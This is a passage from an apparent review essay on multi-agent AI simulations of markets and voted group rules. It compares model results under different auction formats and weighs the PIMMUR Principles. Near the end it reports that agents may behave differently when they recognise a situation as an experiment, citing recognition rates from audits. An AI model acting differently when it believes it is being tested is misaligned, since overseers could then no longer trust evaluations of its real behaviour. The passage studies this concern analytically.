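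Part of the difference comes from random pairing rather than how agents behave, because a buyer is sometimes paired with a seller whose costs are too high. Even if every pair that could gain from trading did trade, the average gain would be 101.25 points, or 84% of the maximum. Pairing alone could therefore account for about half of the 32-point gap between the first and last rows, and Gemini's 81.0% is close to the best possible result with random pairing.

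This experiment mostly supports the idea that voted rules matter, because groups with the same members can end up with very different wealth if they adopt different rules, even if nobody's preferences have changed. But it weakens general conclusions about models drawn from a single procedure, since Gemini did much better than Claude Sonnet with sealed bids and much worse in the open auction. Similarly, the order among the Claude agents in the simulated town may depend on the town's constitution as well as the model. The agents in these markets couldn't choose their rules, so the results don't show whether groups that start alike would choose different ones.

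### Groups of agents as a subject of their own

Much of this criticism assumes that the agents stand in for people. Some researchers instead want to know what groups of agents will do when companies give them shared budgets and some control over their own rules. *The PIMMUR Principles* accepts this aim and says its principles don't apply to studies of how a particular group of agents behaves. From this point of view, contributions that never decline are a fact about the models, not a failed replication.

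This is a good reply to the human benchmark. It also answers part of the worry about shared opinions, since a rule binds the group just as firmly whether it comes from a model's training or from debate. Where the rule came from still matters to anyone who wants a different one, because changing the debate won't help much if every agent starts with the same answer.

The reply is much weaker against the effects of format. A company's agents will have particular prompts, and a simulation with other prompts may predict the wrong behaviour even if it uses the same model. Recognition also remains a concern, because agents may act differently if they think a situation is an experiment rather than real work. An earlier pilot by the same auditors found a recognition rate of 50.8% across 39 papers that used older models. The two samples differ, so the rise to 65.2% is only weak evidence that newer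 models recognise experiments more often.

A study of machine groups for their own sake therefore needs to use the same models, prompts and voting procedure as the real group will, or a range of each wide enough to include them. It also needs a real group to check its predictions against.
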